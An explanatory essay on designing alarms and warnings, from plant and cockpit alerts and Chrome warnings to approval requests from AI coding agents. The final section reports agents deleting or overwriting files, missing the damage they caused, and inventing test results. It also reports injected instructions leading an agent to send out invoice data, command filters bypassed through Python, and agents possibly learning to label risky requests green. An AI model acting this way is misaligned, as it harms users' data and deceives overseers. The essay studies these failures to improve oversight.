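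Colour, wording and pitch changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. By Hellier and Edworthy's exponent for pitch, the rise from 500 to 2,500 hertz would by itself make a sound seem about 1.8 times as urgent. Students may have checked the red alarm partly because it felt urgent, not only because they knew it was usually true. Bustamante and Bliss cite earlier work by Burt and colleagues as evidence that reliability matters much more than perceived urgency, but their own experiment could not test this because the more urgent signal was always the more reliable one.

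#### How many levels help

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared alarm systems with one, two and three levels. Forty-four students ran a simulated chemical plant, where each alert meant that a container might be faulty. They had five seconds to decide whether to repair it and no way to check. Each system produced 68 alerts per 100 containers.

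| System | Signal | Alerts | Share true | Average number of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | red | 68 | 43 per cent | 38 |
| Two levels | yellow | 52 | 29 per cent | 12 |
| | red | 16 | 88 per cent | 16 |
| Three levels | yellow | 34 | 18 per cent | 1 |
| | amber | 18 | 50 per cent | 12 |
| | red | 16 | 88 per cent | 16 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with three alert levels and the most with one. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, as the number of real faults they missed did not fall significantly. With three levels, they ignored almost every yellow alert, although about six of the 34 signaled real faults.

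Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that these students may have reduced the system to two choices, treating yellow as normal and anything stronger as an alarm. If so, an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold might work as well. A later experiment, *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this. The three-level system and a strict one-level alarm both helped people tell real faults from false ones better than a sensitive one-level alarm did. People missed the fewest faults with the strict alarm, even though the alarm itself missed more of them. They probably trusted it enough to respond more often.

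Likelihood alarms can also worsen performance. Wickens and Colcombe tested them on 24 student pilots, who kept a cursor inside a rectangle while watching a display of nearby aircraft for possible conflicts. The ordinary alert turned the border of the display red or said "conflict". The likelihood alarm added an amber border or the word "traffic" for borderline cases. It brought no general benefit. In the first of two experiments, tracking errors were about 7 per cent larger with it, and it slowed responses when tracking was difficult.

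The most likely reason for the difference is that more than 70 per cent of the pilots' ordinary alerts were already true, compared with 18 per cent in Bustamante and Bliss's study and 43 per cent in Wiczorek and colleagues' study. When most alerts are true, an extra level gives people one more thing to interpret and prevents few wasted responses. A designer should therefore try to improve the detector or its threshold first, and grade alarms by likelihood only if many will still be false.

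### Severity, time and probability in one cue

A system could try to combine all three parts of the hazard level in one signal. Severity and probability are usually multiplied. Suppose one alarm means a 5 per cent chance of an explosion costing £10 million, and another means a 90 per cent chance of compressor damage costing £100,000. The expected losses are £500,000 and £90,000, so the explosion matters more. A likelihood alarm would still show the compressor in red and the explosion in yellow.

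The order in which to handle alarms also depends on the time available. If the operator has 20 minutes to prevent the explosion and 3 minutes to save the compressor, and each job takes 2 minutes, the best plan is to save the compressor first and then prevent the explosion. If there is time for only one job, the operator should prevent the explosion. A more urgent sound can show which alarm to handle first or which one matters more, but when there is time for both jobs, these are different alarms.

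A single scale works better for one hazard that develops over time, because the hazard's probability and the time left to respond tend to change together. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, explains that a collision alert becomes less certain the further ahead it predicts, since the wind may shift or a pilot may turn. An alert with almost no look-ahead could be perfectly accurate, but it would leave the pilot no time to avoid the collision. A distant conflict is therefore less certain and less urgent than a close one, so the signal should start mild and strengthen as the aircraft approach each other. The FAA similarly advises that signals for windshear or terrain cautions should be consistent with those for the time-critical warnings they may become.

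Different kinds of hazard are harder to place on one scale. A sensible compromise is for sound and colour to show how soon to act, as Patterson's sounds did. Engineers can then use severity to rank alarms that need a response at about the same time, as with the vessel and the compressor in the refinery table. They can allow for probability when they set the threshold, or state it in words on the display. Wiczorek and colleagues did both, with messages describing a container's molecular weight as "potentially", "probably" or definitely too high.

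Making a signal milder because it is probably false is riskier when the harm could be severe. The students who ignored 33 of 34 yellow alerts were right to do so under the task's rules, because the penalty for missing a fault was no larger than the penalty for an unnecessary repair. None of these likelihood-alarm experiments varied the severity of the fault, so they do not show whether people would take a yellow alert more seriously if it warned of an explosion. Until someone tests this, a refinery should not use a mild signal for a possible explosion just because the alarm is often false.

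## Browser warnings that ask people to stop

Most alarms in cars, cockpits and refineries call for quick action. A browser warning instead interrupts something a person has chosen to do, such as opening a website or a downloaded file, and the safe response is usually to go back. The browser has normally blocked the page or file already, so the danger begins only if the person clicks to continue. The severity and likelihood of the harm still matter, but there is no deadline for deciding.

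### Frightening pictures

Before a browser exchanges private data with a website, it checks the site's certificate, a digital document that proves the site's identity. If the check fails, an attacker on the network may be posing as the site to read passwords or messages, but the cause is often harmless, such as a badly configured server or the login page of a Wi-Fi network.

Earlier field data showed that Chrome users ignored 70 per cent of certificate warnings, while Firefox users ignored only 33 per cent. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome’s SSL Warning* (2014), Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested whether the design of the warnings explained the difference. Over ten days in August 2013, they showed Chrome users one of seven versions and recorded responses to 130,754 warnings during ordinary browsing.

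| Warning shown in Chrome | Turned back |
|---|---|
| Chrome's usual warning | 32.1 per cent |
| with a policeman staring at the reader | 31.1 per cent |
| with a criminal staring at the reader | 33.5 per cent |
| with a red traffic light | 31.2 per cent |
| Copy of Firefox's warning | 43.9 per cent |
| the copy without its picture of a person | 44.1 per cent |
| the copy in Google's colours and style | 44.2 per cent |

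Of the alarming pictures, only the one of a criminal made more people turn back, and only by 1.4 percentage points. Felt and colleagues think this may be due to fear. The replica of Firefox's warning raised the share of people who turned back by 12 percentage points, with or without its picture and whatever its colours, so the likely causes are its wording, its layout and its clear default choice.

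The Firefox copy also hid the button for continuing until people clicked "I Understand the Risks". The researchers doubted that this extra step mattered, because 98 per cent of those who took it went on to the site. But that figure leaves out anyone who would have clicked a visible button and never looked for a hidden one, so hiding the button may have contributed.

### A safe button that stands out

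Chrome's designers then redesigned the warning to encourage the choice they wanted people to make, which Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) call opinionated design in *Improving SSL Warnings*. The old warning had made going back and continuing look equally attractive. The new one had a bright blue button for going back, and people had to click "Advanced" to find a plain grey link for continuing. It also had a red lock on a grey background and much shorter, simpler text.

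The researchers tested four versions of the warning to separate the effect of its wording from that of its design. The test ran for a month in the summer of 2014 on people who used pre-release versions of Chrome in English.

| Text | Design | Warnings shown | Turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 4,551 | 30.9 per cent |
| new | old | 4,075 | 32.1 per cent |
| new | new, grey background | 4,633 | 58.3 per cent |
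| new | new, yellow background | 4,528 | 53.3 per cent |

The new text alone added 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. The new design added another 26 points. Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014, and people then turned back at 62 per cent of 20.2 million warnings, up from 37 per cent of 24.7 million before the release. The rate was still 61 per cent around the end of the year, so novelty cannot explain much of the rise. Most people saw at most one certificate warning a month, so they had little chance to get used to it.

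The lock, the background and the buttons all changed together, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much the buttons contributed. But the buttons probably mattered most, because a red traffic light had no effect the year before, and a yellow background made people five points less likely to turn back than a grey one, the opposite of what ratings of coloured labels would suggest. Making the safe choice easy to see and the unsafe one harder to find seems to have worked much better than making the page look dangerous.

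Felt and colleagues had another reason not to make the page red. They reserved red backgrounds for warnings about malicious software and phishing (messages or sites that pose as trustworthy ones to steal information), because those warnings were false much less often. If certificate warnings had also been red, people who found them false might have stopped believing the malware and phishing warnings. The FAA limits the use of red in cockpits for much the same reason.

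### Turning back without understanding

The researchers failed at their main goal, which was to help people make an informed decision. They collected 7,537 answers to short online surveys, each with a picture of a warning and a question about it. The pictures showed the text of either the new warning or one of four existing ones, all in the same layout.

One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking e-mail might let a hacker read the e-mail or let malicious software onto the computer. The first answer is correct, and 49 per cent chose it with the new text, compared with 38 per cent with Chrome's old text. This was an improvement, but people guessing at random would have done as well. People who choose the wrong answer may rely on antivirus software, which does not protect against an eavesdropper on the network.

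People also overestimated how much a hacker could see. When the warning concerned a bank's website, only 18 per cent of those who read the new text chose bank statements as the information at risk, while 65 per cent chose everything on the list, including documents on their own computer. They were better at judging how likely an attack was. Whichever text they read, they thought an attack more likely on a banking site than on a site for watching films, which is sensible because banks seldom misconfigure their certificates.

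This matters because turning back is not always the right decision. Chrome's statistics did not show which warnings signalled real attacks. If 2 in 100 did, and people turned back equally often from real and false ones, the rise from 37 to 62 per cent would protect one more person from an attack in every 200 warnings and turn away 49 more who were in no danger. That is worthwhile if an attack does more than 49 times as much harm as an abandoned visit, which is plausible for a bank but less so for a page of recipes. A person who understood the warning could tell these cases apart, but a prominent button pushes everyone to turn back in both.

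Hiding the link may also make people think they cannot continue, so they switch to a browser that lets them. Some participants in an earlier laboratory study asked to switch when they saw Firefox's warning. The researchers monitored Chrome's help pages and saw no complaints from people who could not find the link, but people who changed browsers instead would not have complained there.

### Two levels of warning for downloads

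In July 2024, Google described a redesign of Chrome's warnings about downloaded files. Unlike the certificate warning, the redesigned warnings separate files Google is fairly sure are harmful from files it only suspects. 9to5Google's *Google on how Chrome’s new downloads tray UI is better for security* (2024) lists the criteria.

| Level | Icon | Google's confidence | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
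| Suspicious | grey triangle | lower | unknown |
| Dangerous | red stop sign | high | high |

The two-level warning is a likelihood alarm of the kind Sorkin and his colleagues proposed. Google (2024) reported that people bypassed fewer warnings and heeded them more quickly after the redesign, but gave no figures. The redesign also replaced short messages with more detailed ones, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from having two levels.

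The suspicious level seems to pick out riskier files. When users agree to let Google scan the contents of suspicious files, it finds malicious software more than 50 times as often as in downloads in general. Most suspicious files could still be harmless. If one download in 10,000 were malicious, for example, 50 times that rate would be one in 200. A grey triangle suits that probability but could understate the severity, since a malicious file marked as suspicious may do as much damage as one with a red sign.

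Ignoring a mild download warning in Chrome is safer than ignoring a yellow alert in Wiczorek and colleagues' simulated chemical plant, because Chrome has already blocked the file. If the person does nothing, the file stays blocked and the warning disappears from the download history after an hour. The danger is that people who want the file badly enough will override the block, and a mild warning may do little to stop them.

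Google has also reduced how many doubtful cases people have to judge. Chrome used to prompt users of Enhanced Protection, an optional mode with stronger checks, each time before sending a suspicious file for scanning. By July 2024, Google was changing Chrome to scan these files automatically where possible and warn users if the scan found a problem.

### The same levels for websites

The two levels are still in use in 2026. On its help page, Google explains that "dangerous" covers malicious software and programs that make unwanted changes to a device. "Suspicious" covers uncommon files and those that may be meant to evade detection, such as password-protected archives. Chrome also labels files "unverified" if they arrive while its safety checks are off, and treats "insecure" as a separate reason for blocking.

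On 20 October 2026, Google announced that it had extended the scheme to websites for people in Enhanced Protection. Previously, these users saw a full red page for a site known to be malicious and nothing for one that only looked doubtful. Now a site that resembles known scams can trigger a suspicious-site warning, while dangerous sites still trigger the red page. *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the new warning as a pop-up that lets people go back or mark the site as safe.

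The milder design is meant to let Chrome warn more often. Google can now flag pages when the evidence against them is too weak for a red screen (Rijo, 2026, *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*). Rijo notes that Google has not published its thresholds, how many extra warnings it expects, or a way for site owners to contest a mistake. An honest shop that uses countdown timers and prominent download buttons might look enough like a scam to get a warning.

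Google has not yet released evidence on how people respond to the new pop-ups. It claims that Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer from scams than the standard mode, but that figure compares the average number of warnings each group sees, according to *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (Pogorelec, 2026). Extra warnings under Enhanced Protection would raise the figure even if they were all false. A better measure would be how many people in each group lose money or have an account stolen.

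Other warnings may add to the number people see. Google (2025) planned to have Chrome ask for permission, from October 2026, before a person first opens any public site that does not encrypt its connection. The certificate warning was still effective in 2014, when people saw it about once a month, but it might not be if similar requests came every day.

### Messages that tell people to hurry

An on-screen message can feel urgent because of cues that the harm would be severe, such as a red page or a mention of stolen passwords, or cues that the person must act soon, such as a deadline or countdown. An engine fire alarm needs both kinds of cue, but a website warning needs only cues of severity, because the person can take as long as they like to decide.

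Fraudsters often use both cues at once, as in a message that a bank account will close today unless its owner logs in. *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* (Lyu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) cites a content analysis that found fear-inducing tactics in more than 60 per cent of phishing e-mails. It also cites an experiment in which college students were more likely to respond to fraudulent messages that set a time limit.

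Hurrying makes people worse at spotting fraud, but not always by much. In *Email fraud* (2019), Jones, Towse and colleagues asked 224 university students and staff to judge 36 e-mails, half of them phishing. Some had five minutes, or about 8 seconds per e-mail. The rest worked at their own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers measured how well people told phishing from legitimate e-mails using d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises with accuracy, regardless of how suspicious a person is in general. It averaged 1.00 with the time limit and 1.19 without.

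For someone with no bias towards either answer, that difference means getting about 69 per cent right instead of 72. But the participants all knew that some of the e-mails were fraudulent and that they could win a prize for accuracy. Haste might have more effect on people who are clearing their inbox before a meeting and have no such reminder.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on the kind of fraud. They adapted real fraud cases into short scenarios, some offering a gain and others threatening a loss, and mixed them with legitimate ones. People judged which were legitimate, with or without time pressure. Time pressure made them more likely to believe the fraudulent threats but had no significant effect on how they judged the fraudulent offers.

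The researchers' explanation is that people can spot an offer that is too good to be true at a glance, but have to read more carefully to detect a false threat. Real banks do sometimes write to say something is wrong. In a preliminary test, 18 people had found the fraudulent threats and offers about equally authentic and reasonable, so the threats were probably not just better written.

In both experiments, the researchers imposed the time limit, but readers can ignore a deadline in an e-mail, so its effect depends on whether they believe it. *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) tracked people's eyes as they handled e-mail. Those who fell for a fake invitation to a shared document had read it for 3 seconds before clicking, compared with 7 seconds for those who clicked but did not fall for it. For an e-mail with a convincing web address, the times were 6 and 16 seconds. For a third e-mail, which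 was easier to recognise as phishing, the times did not differ significantly. Reading briefly may cause mistakes, but people who already trust a message also have less reason to read it closely.

### Severity without haste

The case against cues of haste in browser warnings is therefore fairly good. They would push people to decide quickly when taking longer does no harm, and the experiments on fraud suggest that quick decisions are less accurate. They would also make genuine warnings look more like scams. In a ClickFix scam, for example, a web page displays a fake technical problem and tells the visitor to fix it by copying a command, which installs malicious software when run. Chrome now warns Enhanced Protection users who copy a command it classifies as dangerous, and a calm warning contrasts with the scam page's pressure to act quickly.

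The evidence on severity is harder to interpret. In Chrome, pictures and text that conveyed danger barely changed what people did, but the researchers did not measure how carefully anyone read. People read little in any case, since they decided within 2.1 seconds on half of all certificate warnings. Lyu and colleagues found that threats of loss deceived people more than offers of gain did, and argue that fear can reduce attention to the details of a message. But they compared losses with gains, not severe losses with mild ones, so their results do not show that stating a severe harm makes people careless. The clearest danger is a threat combined with a deadline, because the threat gives people a reason to act and the deadline discourages them from checking it.

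Slowing people down may help if the delay gives them something to think about. An extra click in the copy of Firefox's warning stopped only 2 per cent of the people who reached it. The real Firefox warning also had a separate window with more technical information, where 15 per cent turned back. Some may just have found the window tiresome, but a short, specific explanation when people try to override a warning seems more promising than a brighter colour.

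## Urgency cues in approval requests from AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running commands, editing files or sending e-mail. Most agents ask a person to allow or refuse some of these actions. This approval request works much like a browser warning, because the agent waits for an answer before acting. Chrome users in 2014 saw at most about one certificate warning a month, but someone supervising a coding agent may face hundreds of requests in one session, according to Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. If all the requests look alike, one to delete a database will feel no more urgent than one to run a routine test.

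### What triggers a request and what it shows

Zhong and colleagues compared the default rules of six coding agents. The table shows what happens when the agents use their built-in file tools.

| Agent | Changing a file in the project | Files outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | asks | asks |
| Codex CLI | goes ahead | asks before reading, refuses to write |
| OpenCode | goes ahead | asks |
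| Gemini CLI | asks | refuses |
| Cursor | goes ahead | goes ahead |
| VS Code Copilot | asks | refuses |

These rules depend on where a file is, which is only a rough guide to how much harm a change would do. A project folder can hold disposable test data or the only copy of a year's work. The agents can also use shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), which the file rules do not cover, so most of the six compare each command with a list of patterns to decide whether to run it, refuse it or ask. Claude Code has about 150 such patterns by default and OpenCode has 10.

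*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a finer set of rules for agents on a scientific computing platform. The agents can read anything relevant to a task without asking, and can edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders. They always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because changing the agent's settings there could alter its permissions. They also ask before submitting any workflow. Users can reduce the agent's autonomy by having it only propose changes, or increase it by turning off the requests.

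In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Claude and Codex asked for approval by default, though they also seemed to have a model review some actions. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. They also found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controls. They conclude that commercial agents tend towards two extremes, either asking often or relying on an automatic reviewer that users can hardly see or control.

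Some agents estimate risk to decide whether to ask for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Cursor among the systems that ask only when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Published descriptions of these agents rarely mention showing the person a risk level in the request.

Zhong and colleagues reproduce a request from Codex that has no urgency cues. The user had asked the agent to replace one word in a file outside the project. Codex displayed a dense line of shell script and asked whether to run it. One answer was to approve it and stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A user who chose that answer to save time would have approved far more than one small edit, and nothing in the request's appearance signalled this.

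### How often people approve

Anthropic, the developer of Claude Code, reports in a post on the tool's auto mode setting that users approve 93 per cent of its permission requests. That rate alone does not show that they are careless, because a perfectly careful person would approve 99 per cent if only one request in a hundred were dangerous. The share of dangerous requests that people approve would be more useful, but it is hard to measure outside an experiment.

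Other evidence also suggests that people review requests less closely than they should. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 201 developers, of whom 73 per cent knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. The odds that these developers approved actions without close review were 2.76 times as high as for the others, even after the researchers allowed for how often and how long each person had used agents. Some may have known of incidents because they had caused them. Developers in safety-critical work also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey.

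Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to take the same care with its requests. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Reviewing code may seem more worthwhile than reviewing a request that is holding up the work, because developers can test code and read it again later.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides behavioural evidence rather than self-reports. As people reviewed more code from AI agents, they approved a larger share of it and wrote 28 per cent fewer comments. Some of this change may be reasonable, since a reviewer who has seen an agent do good work can trust it more. But reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to cut their comments more, which the paper interprets mainly as a loss of effort. Reviewing finished code differs from approving an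 action, so the figure cannot show how quickly people tire of permission requests.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they decide whether to let an AI agent act. People considered an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They were most reluctant to allow destructive actions, privileged access and the use of sensitive data. Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. They also want approval requests to show more clearly whether a person could undo the action.

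### What went wrong in 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from issue pages on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The researchers classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and checked its work.

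In the 207 incidents and attacks, agents mostly overwrote files (44 per cent) or deleted them (39 per cent), and the rest involved leaked secrets such as passwords. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, which "~" also stands for. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40 per cent described permanent losses.

The agents were poor judges of what they had done. In 68 per cent of the reports that described an agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11 per cent, it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results.

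Problems with human review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting called "YOLO mode". In 31, the request did not give the person enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Some cases involved both problems, so the two counts add up to more than 105.

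An urgency cue would directly address only the smaller of these problems, since people who have turned off the requests will never see it. It might help them indirectly. If an agent could identify harmless actions and stop asking about them, fewer people would have a reason to turn off the requests.

These counts do not show how often agents damage files. People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a small edit they quickly reversed, and nobody knows how many harmless actions the same agents carried out. The reports are more useful as evidence of how requests fail.

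### Green, yellow and red requests

One possible urgency cue is a green, yellow or red mark on each request, showing how reversible the action is. This would resemble the refinery's ranking by severity and time. An approval request has no deadline, because the agent waits, but reversibility determines whether a person who approves a mistake will have time to correct it.

Reversibility alone would put some minor actions at the top level. Nobody can reliably take back an e-mail, so a note that confirms a lunch date would get the same red mark as the deletion of a company's only customer database. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore sorts actions by both reversibility and impact, meaning how much damage a wrong action would do. It uses the result to decide which actions to refuse, which to allow and which to send to a person, without colours. A simple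 scheme that combined the two might look like this:

| | Small impact | Large impact |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | green: rename a file in a project with saved versions | yellow: change a setting on a live website |
| Hard to undo | yellow: send a routine e-mail | red: delete the only copy of a database |

Four categories are a simplification. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), an earlier scheme for agents that operate mobile apps, has four grades for reversibility alone, from actions that a person can reverse instantly to those that nobody can reverse without help from outside the app. It also grades overall impact. An agent can take a minimal-impact action on its own, needs confirmation for a moderate one, and cannot carry out a significant one automatically.

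An action's reversibility and impact don't show how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose someone asks an agent to delete old backups every Friday. Each deletion is permanent and could be serious, so every request is red, even though the person wants all of them. After a few months, they may approve red requests by reflex, including one to delete the wrong folder. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user intended. A request could show the possible damage by colour and explain any mismatch with the task in a short sentence, such as "You asked me to delete backups from 2024, and this folder is from 2026."

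As in a browser warning, the cue should convey severity without haste, even though a waiting agent costs its user time.

### Testing what a request shows

No published experiment seems to have measured whether green, yellow and red marks change people's decisions when an agent asks for permission. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, which varied how much information the request gave. It focused on requests that look harmless but complete a workflow the user has forbidden.

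In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only someone who knows where the data came from can see the problem.

Eighty volunteers reviewed an agent's requests, with 20 people assigned to each of four versions. The plain version briefly described the action. Another added exact details, such as the file and recipient. A third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log version but connected them, with a statement that the attachment came from the full invoice data and would go to the auditor. It did not indicate whether this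 broke the rules. Each person judged six harmless requests and six harmful ones.

| Request | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 55.0 per cent | 91.7 per cent | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3 per cent | 90.0 per cent | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and log | 32.5 per cent | 87.5 per cent | 38.6 seconds |
| Connected explanation | 24.2 per cent | 85.8 per cent | 33.2 seconds |

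People given more information were much less likely to approve harmful requests and only slightly less likely to approve harmless ones. The benefit of connecting the facts is less certain. After adjustment, harmful approvals were 7.9 points lower than with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each version, so a single sentence may not be enough to explain a long chain.

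A colour conveys much less than any of these additions. Nobody will spend 33 seconds reading each of hundreds of requests a day, but a colour might still draw attention to the ones that deserve it. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, which is unusual. People who meet one harmful request in a hundred would probably be less alert, and might benefit more from a signal to slow down.

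*Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a system that marks a chatbot's replies green for no issues, yellow for low risk and red for high risk. Users can click to see the reasons or carry on chatting, because the system never blocks anything. An approval request does stop the agent, so a red mark on one would appear when the person has to choose.

A stronger warning may not change behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some saw a label saying that the chatbot was an AI, some saw one saying that it was sycophantic, and some saw one that also described the effects of sycophancy. The two labels that mentioned sycophancy made people think the chatbot was less objective, but did little to reduce its influence on them. Ratings of warning labels on chemicals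 were misleading in the same way. A test of coloured approval requests should therefore count how many harmful and harmless requests people approve, rather than rely on asking them how risky each request looked.

### How many red requests would be real

Even if people respond to the colours, the marks will help only if enough of the red requests are dangerous. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A scorer marks 90 per cent of the dangerous actions red, but also 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

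| Mark | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 9 | about 50 | 15 per cent |
| Green | 1 | about 940 | 0.1 per cent |

Most red requests are false alarms because dangerous actions are so rare, as with a detector of rare faults. Catching more of the dangerous actions would hardly change this. If the scorer caught all 10, 17 per cent of red requests would involve real danger. Cutting its false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent instead would raise that share to 48 per cent.

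A red mark can still be useful when only 15 per cent of the requests it flags are dangerous. Checking every red request is worthwhile if missing a dangerous action does more than about 5.5 times as much harm as a wasted check, and deleting a database easily does that much harm. Checking every green request is worthwhile only if a miss does about 940 times as much harm as a wasted check.

The marks would also save a lot of time. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers took 33 seconds per review with the connected explanation. At that rate, checking all 1,000 actions would take over nine hours, while checking only the 58 or so red ones would take about half an hour. But the person has to know that most red requests are harmless. Otherwise, after a dozen false alarms in a row, they will probably conclude that red means nothing.

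### Whether anyone can score the hazard

The example assumes that each action is either dangerous or not, and that someone can tell which. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) examined both assumptions with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. He chose mostly hard cases and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as too dangerous to carry out. Some looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages that a single command can restore. Others contained a destructive command hidden in encoded text.

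Three simulated reviewers then labelled the same actions. All were language models, instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.52, about halfway between the two. If they would agree 40 per cent of the time by chance, for instance, a kappa of 0.52 means that they agreed about 71 per cent of the time.

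The cautious and strict reviewers agreed fairly well (kappa = 0.71). The pragmatic reviewer differed more from them, labelling 87 actions safe compared with the cautious reviewer's 45. Turan concludes that there is no single correct label for an agent to learn.

Turan's result is weak evidence about people because he gave his three reviewer personas different attitudes to risk, so some disagreement was to be expected. Real colleagues might agree more, or might disagree for reasons the personas didn't capture. Still, the pattern suggests a practical distinction between ranking actions by risk and deciding which ones need approval. Two people may agree that deploying software to a test server is riskier than editing a comment, yet disagree about whether the deployment needs approval. If so, a system could rank risks the same way for everyone and let each user or company decide where yellow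 and red begin. Turan did not test whether his reviewers would rank the actions in the same order.

Turan also had a language model score each action's risk from 0 to 100. On these hard cases, the system could catch every dangerous action only by stopping nearly all the harmless ones. At a more lenient threshold, it stopped 26 per cent of the harmless actions. If a scorer stopped the same share of harmless actions in the example of 1,000 actions and caught nine of the ten dangerous ones, only about 3 per cent of red requests would involve dangerous actions. The true figure should be higher, because ordinary work contains more easy cases than Turan's set, but 5 per cent may be optimistic.

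Context makes the hazard harder to judge. The same command can be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another, and in the invoice example the danger came from what the agent had done several steps before. Hossain and colleagues' software returns "unknown" when evidence is missing, as a separate result from "allowed" and "violation". A colour-coded request would need a similar category. Green should mean that the system has found good evidence of safety, and should not be the default for actions it cannot assess.

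### When asking less is safer

A cautious company might want to avoid these problems by having its agents ask about everything. Turan built a simple model of what would happen if reviewers grew tired. A reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a capacity of C requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further request, down to a minimum of 20 per cent:

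chance of catching danger = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of requests so far. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous request among the first 25, but the catch rate falls to half by the 50th request and is a fifth from the 65th on. Turan applied the model to his 125 actions and varied how many of them the system sent to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when asking about everything |
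|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64 per cent | 56 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 25 requests | 64 per cent | 42 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 50 requests | 72 per cent | 22 per cent | 39 per cent |

In this model, requesting approval for every action was less safe than requesting it for only some, because harmless requests used up attention the reviewer needed for dangerous ones. Someone could exploit this by overloading a reviewer with requests.

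Turan states that he assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, and no people took part. The model's reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh and never recovers from fatigue, even after a break, whereas Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved harmful requests in a session of only 12 requests. A company therefore cannot use the table to work out how many requests its staff can handle. The table does show that adding requests can reduce safety if attention declines roughly as the model assumes.

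Turan's best policies still request approval for about two thirds of the actions, because two thirds of his 125 actions were dangerous or needed approval. The case for asking less is much stronger in the example where 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous. With a capacity of 25 and the dangerous actions spread evenly, Turan's formula implies that a reviewer who saw only the red requests would stop about seven of the ten. A reviewer who saw all 1,000 requests would stop about two, even though all ten dangerous actions would be among them.

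### Who should choose the colour

An agent may mark the urgency of its own requests wrongly, even though it knows more than anyone else about what it is trying to do. An agent that has misunderstood a task will probably also misjudge the risk, and one misled by hostile text may describe a harmful action as routine. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, most agents did not notice the damage even after causing it.

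Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent is working well. If they train the agent on that signal, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. An agent that chose its own colours could similarly learn to mark requests green because green requests get approved, even if nobody intended this.

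Fixed rules avoid that problem, because nothing the agent says can change how they apply, and users can read them in advance. They work well for simple boundaries, such as the rule in PegasusAI Studio that an agent must ask before writing outside certain folders. They work badly when they check only the text of a command. In 52 of the 290 reports, a filter checked a command's wording and missed its effect. For instance, a rule that blocks the usual command for deleting files does not stop an agent from deleting them through a short Python program.

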